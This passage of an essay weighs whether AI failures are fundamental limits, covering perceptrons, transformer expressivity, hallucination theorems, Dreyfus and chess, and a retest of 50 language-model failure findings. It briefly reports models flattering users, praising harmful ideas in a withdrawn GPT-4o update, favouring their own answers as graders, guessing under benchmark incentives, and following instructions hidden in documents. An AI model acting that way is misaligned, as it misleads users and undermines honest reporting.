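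According to Rumelhart and colleagues, Minsky and Papert had pointed out that a large enough hidden layer makes any mapping from inputs to outputs possible. Rosenblatt's learning rule was guaranteed to find the right weights for a perceptron if they existed, but nobody had an equally good rule for training hidden layers.

The book's conclusion about layered machines was therefore a guess. In a passage reproduced by Quotewise, Minsky and Papert wrote that confirming or rejecting "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" was an important research problem. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls that judgment the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. It was a bad guess, but no theorem depended on it, and Minsky and Papert had said it might be wrong.

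Backpropagation, the 1985 learning method, works backwards from the output to find how much each connection contributed to an error, then adjusts the connections to reduce it. It was not guaranteed to find a solution, because it could get stuck at weights that no small change would improve. It got stuck twice in hundreds of runs on exclusive-or, and it learned parity for up to eight inputs. The lack of a guarantee mattered much less than one might have expected, and developers still train language models with backpropagation.

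### What can a transformer do in one pass?

Minsky and Papert were also interested in which problems a machine can solve by doing many things at once and which it has to solve step by step. Their main example was connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece. No perceptron whose parts each depend on a limited number of points can determine this on a large enough grid. But a simple program that moves around the figure can do it while storing only two positions, as Liu explains in *Reading Perceptrons* (2023).

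The same distinction matters for transformers. A transformer processes all its input tokens together in a fixed number of layers, so if it has to answer immediately, it performs the same number of successive steps however long the question is. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that such a transformer can solve only problems that a threshold circuit of fixed depth can solve. A threshold circuit is a network of units much like perceptrons, and fixed depth means that it can get wider as the input gets longer but can't get more layers. Computer scientists call this class of problems TC⁰. It includes parity, addition and sorting, which all split into pieces that a machine can work on at the same time.

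Keeping track of shuffled objects is probably not in the class. Suppose five different objects are in a row, and you swap two at a time by following a list of instructions. If a widely held conjecture is true, no fixed-depth transformer can give the final order immediately for lists of every length. The theorem shows only that these transformers are no more powerful than the circuits, so the conjecture is needed to show that the circuits can't do the task. The theorem also assumes that the numbers inside the transformer have limited precision.

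A chain of thought changes the result, because the transformer can write down the order of the objects after each swap and then only has to make one swap at a time. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that the benefit depends on how the number of written steps grows with the input's length. If it grows only with the logarithm of the length, the steps help very little, but if it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can track the objects. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers with a small change to their design can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which include most of what people would call practical computation.

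In 2024, Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma tested a similar theory by training small transformers on tasks such as combining rearrangements. Writing out intermediate steps greatly improved accuracy, especially for transformers with few layers. The theorem about answering immediately still holds, but many leading models now write a chain of thought, so it no longer describes how people normally use them on hard problems.

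Adding layers also greatly increases the number of swaps a transformer can handle. A transformer can combine swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so ten rounds are enough for 1,024 swaps. If each round took three layers, 30 layers could handle 1,024 swaps and 60 layers about a million. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2025 that a transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length can do such tasks. Every transformer still has a limit, but developers can raise it by building deeper ones. This makes it a poor example of a fundamental limit as defined here, because adding enough layers removes the failure at any given length.

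The theorem also guarantees only that the transformer fails on some inputs. For example, a map might have 20 towns, with a coin toss deciding whether a road joins each pair. Checking whether every town can be reached from every other, a connectedness problem, is probably too hard in general for a fixed-depth transformer that answers immediately. But on these random maps the answer is almost always yes, so a model that always answered yes would be wrong on about one map in 26,000.

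The results about chains of thought show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. Long chains of thought often did not help Dai and Fan's models count further, although counting is well within what a transformer can do in principle. Similarly, hidden layers could compute parity in 1969, but nobody knew how to train them to do it.

### Are invented facts inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, define a hallucination as any difference between a model's answer and the correct one. They prove that every language model will hallucinate if people use it to solve problems of every kind. The basic idea is an old one in logic. They number all possible models and prompts, then imagine a world where the correct answer to prompt 1 is something model 1 doesn't say, the correct answer to prompt 2 is something model 2 doesn't say, and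 so on. Every model is therefore wrong about something in that world.

The proof shows that no model can be right in every possible world. It uses a very broad definition of hallucination, which includes replying "I don't know" to a question that has an answer. Nobody chose the facts of our world to contradict the model, and Suzuki and colleagues proved that the rate of false answers can still become negligible.

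Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove something more useful, which is a lower bound on how often certain models make mistakes. It applies to base models, which have been through pre-training but not the later stages. The proof compares producing statements with judging them. Take a collection of statements, half of them true and half randomly chosen false ones, and count a statement as "judged true" if the model gives it a probability above a certain cutoff. Then

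error rate ≥ 2 × (share of statements misjudged) − (number of valid answers ÷ number of wrong answers) − δ

The last term, δ, measures calibration as the difference between how often statements above the cutoff appear in the training text and how often the model produces them. Pre-training pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a nonzero δ could improve its predictions by adjusting its probabilities.

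To illustrate the bound, suppose a training text contains ten statements of people's birthdays: five about Ada, three about Ben, one about Cleo and one about Dev. Two of the ten, or 20%, are about somebody mentioned only once. Alan Turing devised a way to use this share to estimate the chance that the next statement will be about somebody new, which here is about 20%. A model that has learned to state birthdays as often as the text does will then have to guess about 20% of the time, and a guess is wrong 364 times out of 365. So its error rate should be roughly 20%. Cleo and Dev are a clue to how many people the text left out. The mistakes needn't be about them, since the model may remember their birthdays.

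Ten statements are too few for the exact theorem, which subtracts a margin for chance. With a billion statements, 20% of them about people mentioned once, the bound is about 19% if δ is zero. A larger network can't get below that bound, because the information isn't in the text. More text would help only if it repeated the rare facts instead of introducing more people.

This floor is real, but a model can avoid it by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program with a database of questions and a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to anything else and so never invents a fact. The program is badly calibrated in their sense because it declines far more often than the people who wrote the training text. This makes δ large, and the bound no longer rules out a zero error rate. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. GPT-4 was well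 calibrated after pre-training and less so after reinforcement learning, so the theorem's conditions need not hold for the models people use.

Kalai and colleagues argue that released models still guess because of the way developers grade them. In one of their tests, a model asked for Adam Kalai's birthday "if you know" gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave partial credit. When "I don't know" earns nothing, a model does better by guessing a random birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point. If a wrong answer lost nine points, guessing would raise a model's expected score only if it was more than 90% sure. Changing the marking scheme would address this incentive to guess without a new kind of network.

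A model that declines to answer rather than invent anything may also be less useful. Other theorems show that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid statements or leave out some valid ones. The definition of a hallucination matters too. *Innovation* (2026) explains that, in an earlier version of the theory, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain, even a correct new mathematical proof.

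### How often do current models invent facts?

One of the main tests is *AA-Omniscience*, which the company Artificial Analysis introduced with 6,000 questions on 42 topics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). In the company's late-2026 results for *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon tied for the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

That doesn't mean that 4% of their answers were false. The test defines the rate as

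incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

so it leaves out every question the model got right. It measures what a model does when it doesn't produce the right answer. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, describes the model as hallucinating 4.2% of the time, which is a different claim. Voss also reports that this was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. If so, Carbon's wrong answers made up at most about 2.3% of all questions.

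Claude Fable 5.2 shows how much the definition matters. It had the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly. But the questions it didn't answer correctly made up only 21% of the total, so its hallucination rate was about 12 ÷ 21, or 57%, which means it usually guessed when it didn't know the answer.

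A model can also have a very low hallucination rate while answering few questions correctly. On an older set of questions, reported in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model by current standards. About 99% of its responses that weren't correct must have been partial answers or refusals. This makes it a practical version of the program that outputs "I don't know", and shows why anyone comparing models should also look at accuracy.

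Models have become more reliable on this test. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, the best models gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones, so their net scores were only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The newer version isn't directly comparable, but the change of questions is unlikely to explain the rise to 67, because dropping those that had become too easy lowered most models' scores. Gemini's 4% is good evidence that a capable model can learn to decline, as Kalai and colleagues argued, but it isn't evidence against their lower bound, because the bound doesn't apply to such models.

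### Does the proof apply to the next model?

A proof covers every system that meets its conditions, including systems nobody has built yet. This makes it much stronger than a list of failures, but only for as long as developers keep to those conditions. Kalai and colleagues give a neat example from older language models called trigram models, which predicted each word from the two before it. Consider these sentences:

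- She lost it and was completely out of her mind.
- He lost it and was completely out of his mind.

In both cases, the last two words before the choice are "out of", so a trigram model has to treat the sentences identically. If the two sentences are equally common, it will choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time, and no amount of extra training text would change that. A prediction in 1990 that trigram models would always make this mistake would have been right, but it would have been wrong about language models in general, because later models also use earlier words in the sentence.

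Developers add a hidden layer, a chain of thought or a reward for admitting ignorance to make a model work better. Any of these changes can unintentionally produce a model that no longer meets a proof's conditions. Whether a theorem will apply to the next model therefore depends on how that model works and how its developers trained it.

The proof also may not explain all the failures people see. In May 2025, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many D's there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts it answered two or three. This looks like inventing a birthday, since both are confident false answers. But the spelling of a word isn't an arbitrary fact missing from the training text. The related model DeepSeek-R1, which writes a chain of thought, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues therefore attribute the counting error to a poor model and the birthday error to missing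 information.

Voss cites the same research in an article that calls hallucination "not a bug that a patch can fix". The theorem implies roughly this for a base model asked about obscure birthdays. For a released model, one could test the explanation by checking how often the correct facts behind its false answers appear in the training text. If most of those facts appear once or never, missing information is a plausible cause, and the model needs to look things up or decline to answer. If the model also gets widely repeated facts wrong, the theorem doesn't explain those mistakes, and a better model might well stop making them.

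## How did earlier disputes about AI's limits turn out?

People were already arguing in the 1960s about whether AI's remaining failures were only a matter of degree, so we can now check some of their claims. The disputes below are about chess and everyday understanding, the past tense of English verbs, and the use of familiar words in new combinations.

### Does climbing a tree bring you closer to the moon?

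In 1957, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and one would prove an important new mathematical theorem. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared such predictions with the results and found the same pattern of early success on easy tasks followed by unexpected difficulties in several areas.

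Chess programs had moved from a small board to a full one but still played badly. In 1960, a program Simon had helped write lost to a ten-year-old beginner. Government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, but programs still couldn't reliably choose between a word's possible meanings. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel explained that researchers had solved many problems quickly because those were the simplest, and that the few remaining problems were very hard.

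The AI researchers Feigenbaum and Feldman defined progress as movement towards the ultimate goal. Dreyfus objected that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flying to the moon. He later called this mistake the first-step fallacy, a term he took from Bar-Hillel. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes him describing it as the belief that AI lies at the end of a continuum, so that "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress".

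This is a good objection to the trend argument, because a tree climber does get closer to the moon with every branch. But we only know the climber will fail because we can see the top of the tree. Nobody could see how far the methods of 1965 would go, so Dreyfus needed separate evidence of their limits.

That evidence came from a theory of how people think. Simon had recorded a chess player who first noticed that an opposing rook was undefended, and only then worked through possible moves. Dreyfus called the first step "zeroing in" and the second "counting out", and argued that digital computers could only count out. Counting out was enough for checkers (draughts), which offers few choices, but in chess the number of possibilities grows too fast. The difference in degree between simple and complex games, he wrote, "turns out in practice to be a difference in kind". He concluded that the boundary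 was near, and that significant progress in chess or language would require an entirely different sort of computer.

### What did computer chess show?

Hubert Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Seymour Papert's furious reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), reported that Papert had arranged for Dreyfus to play a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and that Dreyfus had lost badly. Dreyfus protested that his claim had been a statement of fact at the time, not a prediction.

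Papert's more important complaint was that Dreyfus asked whether computers could play chess, when the useful question was how well a computer of a given size could play. If Greenblatt's program counted as significant progress, Dreyfus had put the boundary in the wrong place. If it didn't count because it wasn't world champion, the "near" boundary lay beyond what most people can do.

Papert took 7 as a plausible average number of legal moves in checkers and 30 in chess. Looking six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means examining about 118,000 sequences in checkers and 729 million in chess. Examining that many chess sequences was hopeless in 1965. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million sequences a second and could have gone through them all in about four seconds. Looking eight moves ahead would have taken it nearly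 an hour, although real programs save time by skipping many sequences. So Dreyfus was right about the exponential growth, which section 3 calls a rising cost, but how far a program could look ahead depended on the speed of the computer, and computers became fast enough.

Simon's prediction about chess came true thirty years late. Sceptics also misjudged the timing. The AI researcher Drew McDermott told students in 1996 that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admitted the mistake and credited the improvement in chess programs to many small advances rather than a breakthrough, as we would expect from the trend argument.

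McDermott thought Deep Blue was at most "a little bit" intelligent, because it couldn't recognise a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won. But he rejected the argument that its blind search ruled out any intelligence. Individual brain cells are blind too, and people know very little about what their brains do when they choose a move.

Deep Blue's victory refuted Dreyfus's forecast about chess but didn't show that chess had been a first step towards general intelligence. In *Watson Still Can't Think*, Kelly and Dreyfus (2011) treated chess as another game in which something like brute force could win. This wasn't a complete reversal, because Dreyfus had noted in 1965 that programs without human-style shortcuts did at least as well as programs with them. But he had also put chess in a different category from checkers, one where he expected digital computers to get stuck.

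Later game programs also weakened the claim that zeroing in needs a different kind of computer. KataGo's neural network picks out promising moves before any search begins, and it runs on ordinary digital hardware.

### Was Dreyfus right about anything else?

Dreyfus's predictions about everyday understanding were much more accurate. In the 1960s and 1970s, most AI researchers wrote programs that applied explicit rules to stored facts. These programs did well in simplified worlds of toy blocks, but they failed to understand children's stories because they lacked the common sense of a four-year-old. Marvin Minsky had expected the problem of AI to be largely solved within a generation, but in 1982 he called it one of the hardest that science had ever undertaken. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) could fairly say that he had expected this difficulty since 1965.

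He also expected neural networks to fail, because nobody knew how to make a network generalise as people do. He thought they were "merely getting [their] deserved chance", as rule-based programs had in the 1960s. He told a story about a network that the army had trained to spot tanks in a forest. The photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to detect shadows. The story may be a legend, but the network in section 3 that compared textures instead of shapes made a similar mistake.

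Dreyfus suggested that a network might need the size, design and initial connections of a human brain to generalise sensibly. Today's language models have none of these, yet they can answer questions about children's stories that the older programs could not. They also translate well. Machine translation did stall in the 1960s, and rules and dictionaries were never enough to revive it. It eventually recovered when programs on digital computers learned from large numbers of examples instead.

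Dreyfus's comparison with alchemy fits this history better than the tree does. He pointed out that scientists eventually turned lead into gold, but only after giving up alchemy and learning about the nucleus of the atom. Similarly, researchers reached some of AI's original goals after changing their methods. Dreyfus correctly identified the limits of one method but wrongly extended them to every digital computer.

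### Do verbs need a rule?

In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a neural network to form the past tense of English verbs without giving it any rules. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that people use a rule for regular verbs and memorise the irregular ones. They thought the network's errors showed that it had learned the wrong kind of generalisation. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, list their main complaints:

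- The network preferred the correct form for only about 67% of verbs.
- It produced blends such as "ated", which children hardly ever say.
- It often made regular verbs irregular, as in "ping" and "pang". Children usually make the opposite mistake and say "comed".

The network also had a defect that no training could fix. It represented a word as the set of three-sound pieces it contained, ignoring their order and how often each occurred. In the Australian language Oykangand, *algal* means "straight" and *algalgal* means "ramrod straight". Both words consist of the pieces #al, alg, lga, gal and al#, where # marks the edge of the word, so the network had to treat them identically.

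Kirov and Cotterell retested the problem with an encoder-decoder network, a design developed for machine translation. It reads the sounds of a verb in order and writes the past tense one sound at a time. They trained it on 80% of about 4,000 verbs and kept the rest for development and testing. The table compares the network with a program that learns explicit rules.

| Correct past tenses | Neural network | Rule-learning program |
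|---|---|---|
| Regular verbs used in training | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Irregular verbs used in training | 97.6% | 0% |
| New regular verbs | 98.9% | 100% |
| New irregular verbs | 28.6% | 0% |

The 28.6% is less of a failure than it looks, because somebody who has never heard the past tense of "throw" can't know that it is "threw", and "throwed" is a sensible guess. All the network's mistakes on new irregular verbs were of this kind, and the blends had disappeared.

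Kirov and Cotterell concluded that the network had none of the old one's problems, but their list of errors includes "thun" as the past tense of "thin". This looks like an analogy with "spin" and "spun", so it is the same kind of mistake as "pang". Such mistakes had become very rare but had not disappeared. Treating a single surviving error as proof of a fundamental limit would ignore this improvement since 1986.

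The improvement came from a new design that preserves the order of sounds, which the old network couldn't do at any size. Pinker and Prince had been right about the network they examined, but they had also suggested that their theoretical objections would apply to any neural network.

### Does the new network form verbs as people do?

Kirov and Cotterell also claimed that their network behaved like people when given invented verbs. For example, the past tense of "rife" could be "rifed" or "rofe". They measured how closely the network's ranking of such forms matched people's ranking, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The network scored 0.48 on regular forms and 0.45 on irregular ones, while the rule-learning program scored 0.35 and 0.36.

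In *Are we there yet?*, Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019) trained Kirov and Cotterell's network design 20 times from different random starting points. Every version was nearly perfect on the real verbs it had seen. On invented verbs, the match with people ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones, so Kirov and Cotterell had probably been lucky with the one network they trained.

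Individual people differ too, so Corkery and colleagues also treated 50 trained networks as 50 participants and combined their answers. Like people, the networks as a group produced more irregular forms when an invented verb sounded like many real irregular verbs. But they predicted people's choices for particular verbs poorly, and fitted the human data worse than the older rule-based program.

Later research tested whether this was specific to one design or one language. *How do we get there?* (2022) found that transformers also did well on new regular verbs but matched people only weakly on invented ones. *Inflecting when there's no majority* (2020) took up an objection, made by Marcus and others in 1995, that English can't show whether a network has learned the regular ending or just the most common one, because in English the regular ending is the most common. In German, the plural ending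 *-s* is rare, yet people readily add it to unusual new nouns. The encoder-decoder network extended the most common ending to new nouns but didn't use the rarer ones as German speakers did.

Better neural networks learned the past tense, which critics had said they couldn't do, but this didn't answer the objection that they form it differently from people. A company that wants correct English can ignore that objection, but it may be a psychologist's main concern.

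### Can networks combine familiar words in new ways?

Also in 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made a more general objection to neural networks. Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", a property they called systematicity. A mind that builds sentences from symbols will have this property automatically, because the same parts and rules produce both sentences, but a neural network could learn one sentence without the other. They argued that a network that was always systematic would just be a way of implementing a symbolic system.

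Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested the practical side of this claim in 2018 with SCAN, a set of about 20,000 simple commands. For instance, a network had to turn "jump twice" into the actions JUMP JUMP. They tried many networks of the kind then used for translation and varied how the test commands differed from the training commands. The table shows the best results.

| What was new in the test | Commands carried out correctly |
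|---|---|
| A random selection of commands | 99.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", which training had included only on its own | 90.3% |
| Commands that needed longer sequences of actions | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "jump", which training had included only on its own | 1.2% |

A person who knows what "jump" and "walk twice" mean can follow the command "jump twice". The networks nearly always failed at this, although they handled "walk twice" and "look twice" correctly. They probably did better with "turn left" because other commands, such as "walk left", also include a left turn. The networks failed only 0.2% of the random test, so it did not reveal the problem.

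In 2023, Lake and Baroni reported that a standard transformer had passed after they trained it on a long series of small invented languages. The words changed meaning from one language to the next, so the network had to work out each meaning from a few examples instead of memorising it. People and the network both got about 80% right on the same kind of puzzle. The network also made some typically human mistakes, partly because Lake and Baroni had included such mistakes in its training. With similar training, a network failed on less than 1% of the "jump" commands in SCAN.

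This refutes the claim that a standard network can't learn to combine words systematically, but not Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument that nothing about a network guarantees systematicity. Lake and Baroni's network became systematic because they designed its training for that purpose. They could answer that children also get years of practice at combining words, so systematicity may not be guaranteed in people either.

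The network still failed completely on commands that needed longer sequences of actions than it had practised, whereas a program with a rule for "twice" would apply it at any length. So Fodor and Pylyshyn probably could not argue instead that the network had become a symbolic system. In 2025, Woydt and colleagues drew a more pessimistic conclusion from such failures. They argued that this kind of training works only in a very narrow setting and that no neural network yet combines ideas as people do.

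The failure on longer commands did not last either. In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google showed a language model 14 examples of how to break a command into shorter ones. It got at least 99% right on every version of SCAN, including the longer commands, compared with 16% with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt. The same model did badly with the ordinary prompt, so it can't simply have memorised the answers. But the researchers had supplied the method for breaking up commands, which was a large part of what SCAN was meant to test.

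### Which side predicted anything new?

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge long disputes in which neither side gives up after one bad result. He judged whole research programmes, each a series of theories with the same central idea. A programme is progressive if its changes lead to new predictions and some of them come true. It is degenerating if the changes only explain away results it failed to predict. Edmond Halley, for example, used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet decades in advance, which was much more impressive than explaining its path afterwards would have been.

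Dreyfus used this idea against rule-based AI in 1992, and the description fits, but the same standard applies to his own argument. He correctly forecast that rule-based programs would not reach everyday understanding. After a computer had won at chess, however, he repaired his argument by grouping chess with the games that brute force can win. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument has a similar weakness if critics treat every failure as proof that networks aren't systematic and every success as proof that they have become symbolic systems. It becomes testable again if critics say beforehand what a symbolic system would be able to do, such as handle longer commands.

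Some critics did make new predictions. Twenty-five years before the encoder-decoder test, Marcus and others gave a reason to expect trouble with German plurals, and McCoy and colleagues predicted which ciphers GPT-4 would find hard. Both groups predicted the pattern of errors, not just that errors would occur.

Defenders of AI face the same test. If they answer each failure by saying the next system will fix it, they are only repairing their claim, unless they also say which failures will disappear and by when. Researchers risk being proved wrong when they use small training runs to forecast a larger model's accuracy, as Krajewski and colleagues did. Simon took the same risk by giving his predictions a deadline.

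The table lists the forecasts from these disputes that are definite enough to check.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer will be chess champion within ten years | It took forty |
| Reifler, 1957: a machine will read a whole page at a glance in about two years | None was in sight in 1963 |
| Gelernter, 1960: computers will prove interesting theorems in number theory by 1963 | They didn't |
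| Minsky, 1960s: the problem of AI will be largely solved within a generation | It wasn't |
| Dreyfus, 1965: rule-based programs will not reach everyday understanding | They didn't |
| Dreyfus, 1965: chess and language need a different kind of computer | They didn't |
| Dreyfus, 1992: neural networks will probably fail too | Wrong so far |
| Marcus and others, 1995: networks will have trouble with rare but regular endings | True of the network tested in 2020 |
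| McDermott, 1996: computers are many years from challenging the best chess players | One won the next year |

The optimists missed all four of their deadlines, and the critics were right in two cases out of five. The sample is biased, though, since Dreyfus collected several of the optimists' forecasts because they had failed. The optimists were mostly wrong about timing, because computers now win at chess, read pages and prove theorems. The critics were usually right about the systems they examined but wrong when they extended their conclusions to every digital computer or every neural network.

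Lakatos's test doesn't determine when to give up on a research programme, because a degenerating programme can recover. Neural networks attracted little interest for years after *Perceptrons*, and someone applying the test in 1975 would have had good reason to call them degenerating. A way to train hidden layers later revived them, and nobody could have found it by extrapolating from the old perceptrons' results.

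## How often do reported failures of language models disappear?

Old forecasts are a poor guide to how often failures disappear, because people tend to remember the most embarrassing ones. In November 2026, Queen and Zou instead retested 50 widely cited findings about language models. The original papers appeared between late 2022 and late 2025 (Губайловский, 2026, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*). Queen and Zou gave the papers' prompts to 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line to estimate how much of the original effect remained by September 2026.

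On their scale, 1 means an effect is as strong as in the original paper and 0 means it has disappeared. A finding counts as expired at 0.2 or below. If we measure the effect in the citation study by the share of citations that did not exist, which was 55% for GPT-3.5, the finding expires once that share falls to 11%. GPT-4's 18% would have scored about 0.33 and counted as weakened. An expired failure can therefore still occur, and a few models may still show it strongly.

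| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | miscounting letters, inventing citations, missing facts in the middle of a long text |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | inventing names of software packages, following instructions hidden in a document |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | praising whatever the user prefers |

Губайловский reports that the expired findings lasted about 16 months on average. A failure that shrinks at a steady rate to a fifth of its original size in 16 months halves about every seven months. The times varied widely. Models stopped reasoning at excessive length about simple arithmetic within six weeks of the paper that reported the problem, while stereotyped descriptions of Black women as "resilient" lasted more than three years.

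That average understates how long failures last because it leaves out the 28 findings that had not expired. Some of those came from papers less than a year old and may still expire, while others may never expire.

An expired finding may still have been correct about the model it tested. GPT-3.5 did invent most of its citations, whatever later models do. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) points out that the problem arises when someone restates a result about one model as a present-tense claim about language models in general. Such claims are often out of date when they appear. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the median model was 15.6 months old when the study came out, which is about how long the average expired finding took to expire.

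### A failure that weakened: the reversal curse

The persistence and trend arguments lead to different conclusions about the 17 weakened findings, because the failure still occurs, but less often. The label "weakened" alone doesn't show which conclusion is right, because the effect could be falling to zero or levelling off above it.

Queen and Zou describe some of the weakened failures as structural limits. The best known is the reversal curse, which Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named in *The Reversal Curse*. A model that has learned "A is B" may be unable to answer a question that starts from B. In the main experiment, as described in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 make up celebrities and descriptions, then paired them at random so that no model could already know the answers. They trained models on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington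 is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When they gave the models the description and asked for the name, the right name was no more probable than a random one.

Next-word prediction probably explains this. When trained on the sentence, the model learns to predict what comes after "Daphne Barrington", but it never has to predict her name after the film's title. A person who read the sentence would usually learn the connection in both directions.

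More text of the same kind doesn't solve the reversal curse. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) say that it persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most names and facts are rare even in a text collection the size of the internet. Many of them will therefore appear in only one order. On that evidence, the reversal curse is a fundamental limit in the sense used here.

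However, changing the training helps. Golovneva and colleagues trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once with the words in reverse order but the names intact. The sentence about Barrington becomes "'A Journey Through Time' of director the is Daphne Barrington". With the same total computing power, these models did far better than ordinary ones on reversed questions. With the same amount of original text, they also did better on standard tasks.

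*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which learned by predicting the next word, with GLM, which learned by filling in gaps in a text. On one reversed task, Llama scored 0% and GLM scored about 80%. A new training method that let Llama use the words on both sides of a gap raised its score by about 70 points. The reversal curse is therefore a good example of a limit that comes from how a model is trained rather than from neural networks in general.

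The blog post *Challenging AI Paper Claims with Practical Replication* is more dismissive and attributes the original result to a flawed experiment. A failure in one experimental set-up can look more general than it is, but a flaw alone wouldn't easily explain why the two kinds of model scored so differently on the same task, or why Queen and Zou could still detect the effect three years later.

### Does the model lack the fact or fail to find it?

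Released models may have improved on reversed questions without overcoming the underlying problem. A model that can recall a film from its director, but not the director from the film, could list likely directors in its chain of thought and check each one's films. It would fail less often even though it still stored the fact in only one direction.

*GPT-5, Gemini-3 recall lost facts via reasoning* (Dickson, 2026) describes a study by Google Research and the Technion, an Israeli university. The study found that GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had stored 95–98% of the facts tested but couldn't recall about a third without extra reasoning. Reasoning for longer recovered up to 65% of the facts that the models couldn't recall directly. Many wrong answers that look like missing knowledge are therefore failures to recall stored facts, and a bigger training set isn't the only way to reduce them.

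A change much smaller than reversing a sentence can also stop a model from retrieving a fact. A model trained on "The capital of X is Y" may complete that sentence correctly but fail when the prompt is "The capital of X:". Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained one model on facts in five such forms and another on the same facts as plain statements only. They then taught both models new facts, all as plain statements. Both models completed the new statements almost equally well, but their performance differed sharply when the prompt took another form.

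Jang and colleagues also altered the network's internal activity just before it answered, which could make it retrieve a fact it had already learned or prevent it from doing so. This is strong evidence that a model can have a fact and still fail to produce it. They did not test reversed facts in this experiment, so it is still a guess that the same explanation covers the reversal curse.

### Why did some failures get worse?

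Most of the expired findings are failures of capability, where an answer is plainly right or wrong. The findings that persisted or grew are mostly about preferences and judgements. Three grew stronger:

- Models that grade answers favour their own.
- Models give more praise to whatever the user already likes.
- When asked for a random number, models choose some numbers much more often than others.

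One reason may be that developers can easily check a letter count and reward the right answer, whereas users may reward flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because training had made the flattery worse, and the model praised even harmful ideas. Губайловский reports that the company admitted relying too heavily on users' immediate ratings.

Whether a failure has disappeared also depends on how broadly the failure mode is defined. The finding that models abandon correct answers when a user challenges them has expired, while flattery has grown. If both count as "telling users what they want to hear", that failure mode has only partly disappeared. Similarly, the letter-counting failure has expired on the original prompts, but Dai and Fan found that every model still loses count of a long enough row.

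### Is 44% a useful base rate?

Someone who reads about a new failure might start by estimating a 44% chance that it will largely disappear within a few years. Even if the 50 findings were a random sample, the true share could be from about 30% to 58%. The figures for particular kinds of failure are even less certain. For example, five of the nine findings about reasoning expired, which is compatible with a true share from about 21% to 86%.

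Queen and Zou also chose widely cited findings rather than a random sample, and developers have more reason to fix a well-known failure. The prompts were public, so newer models may have trained on them. Papers also become famous partly because their results are striking, and striking results tend to look weaker when retested, as in Alexander's retest. Queen and Zou ran reproduction checks, which should catch some of these cases. All three problems could make 44% too high an estimate for an obscure, newly reported failure.

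Other features of the study tend to make failures look more persistent. Recent findings have had little time to become outdated, and the 20 models include small ones that anyone can download. A single trend line can hide large differences between models. For instance, Queen and Zou found that the strongest models rarely or never invented citations, while some others still did. For someone who uses only the strongest models, a capability failure will probably fade sooner than the trend line implies.

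The kind of failure is usually a better guide to whether it will disappear than the overall percentage of failures that have disappeared. A new report that models get some checkable task wrong is fairly likely to become outdated, but a report that they favour certain people, answers or numbers could remain accurate for years.

### What did one survey call fundamental?

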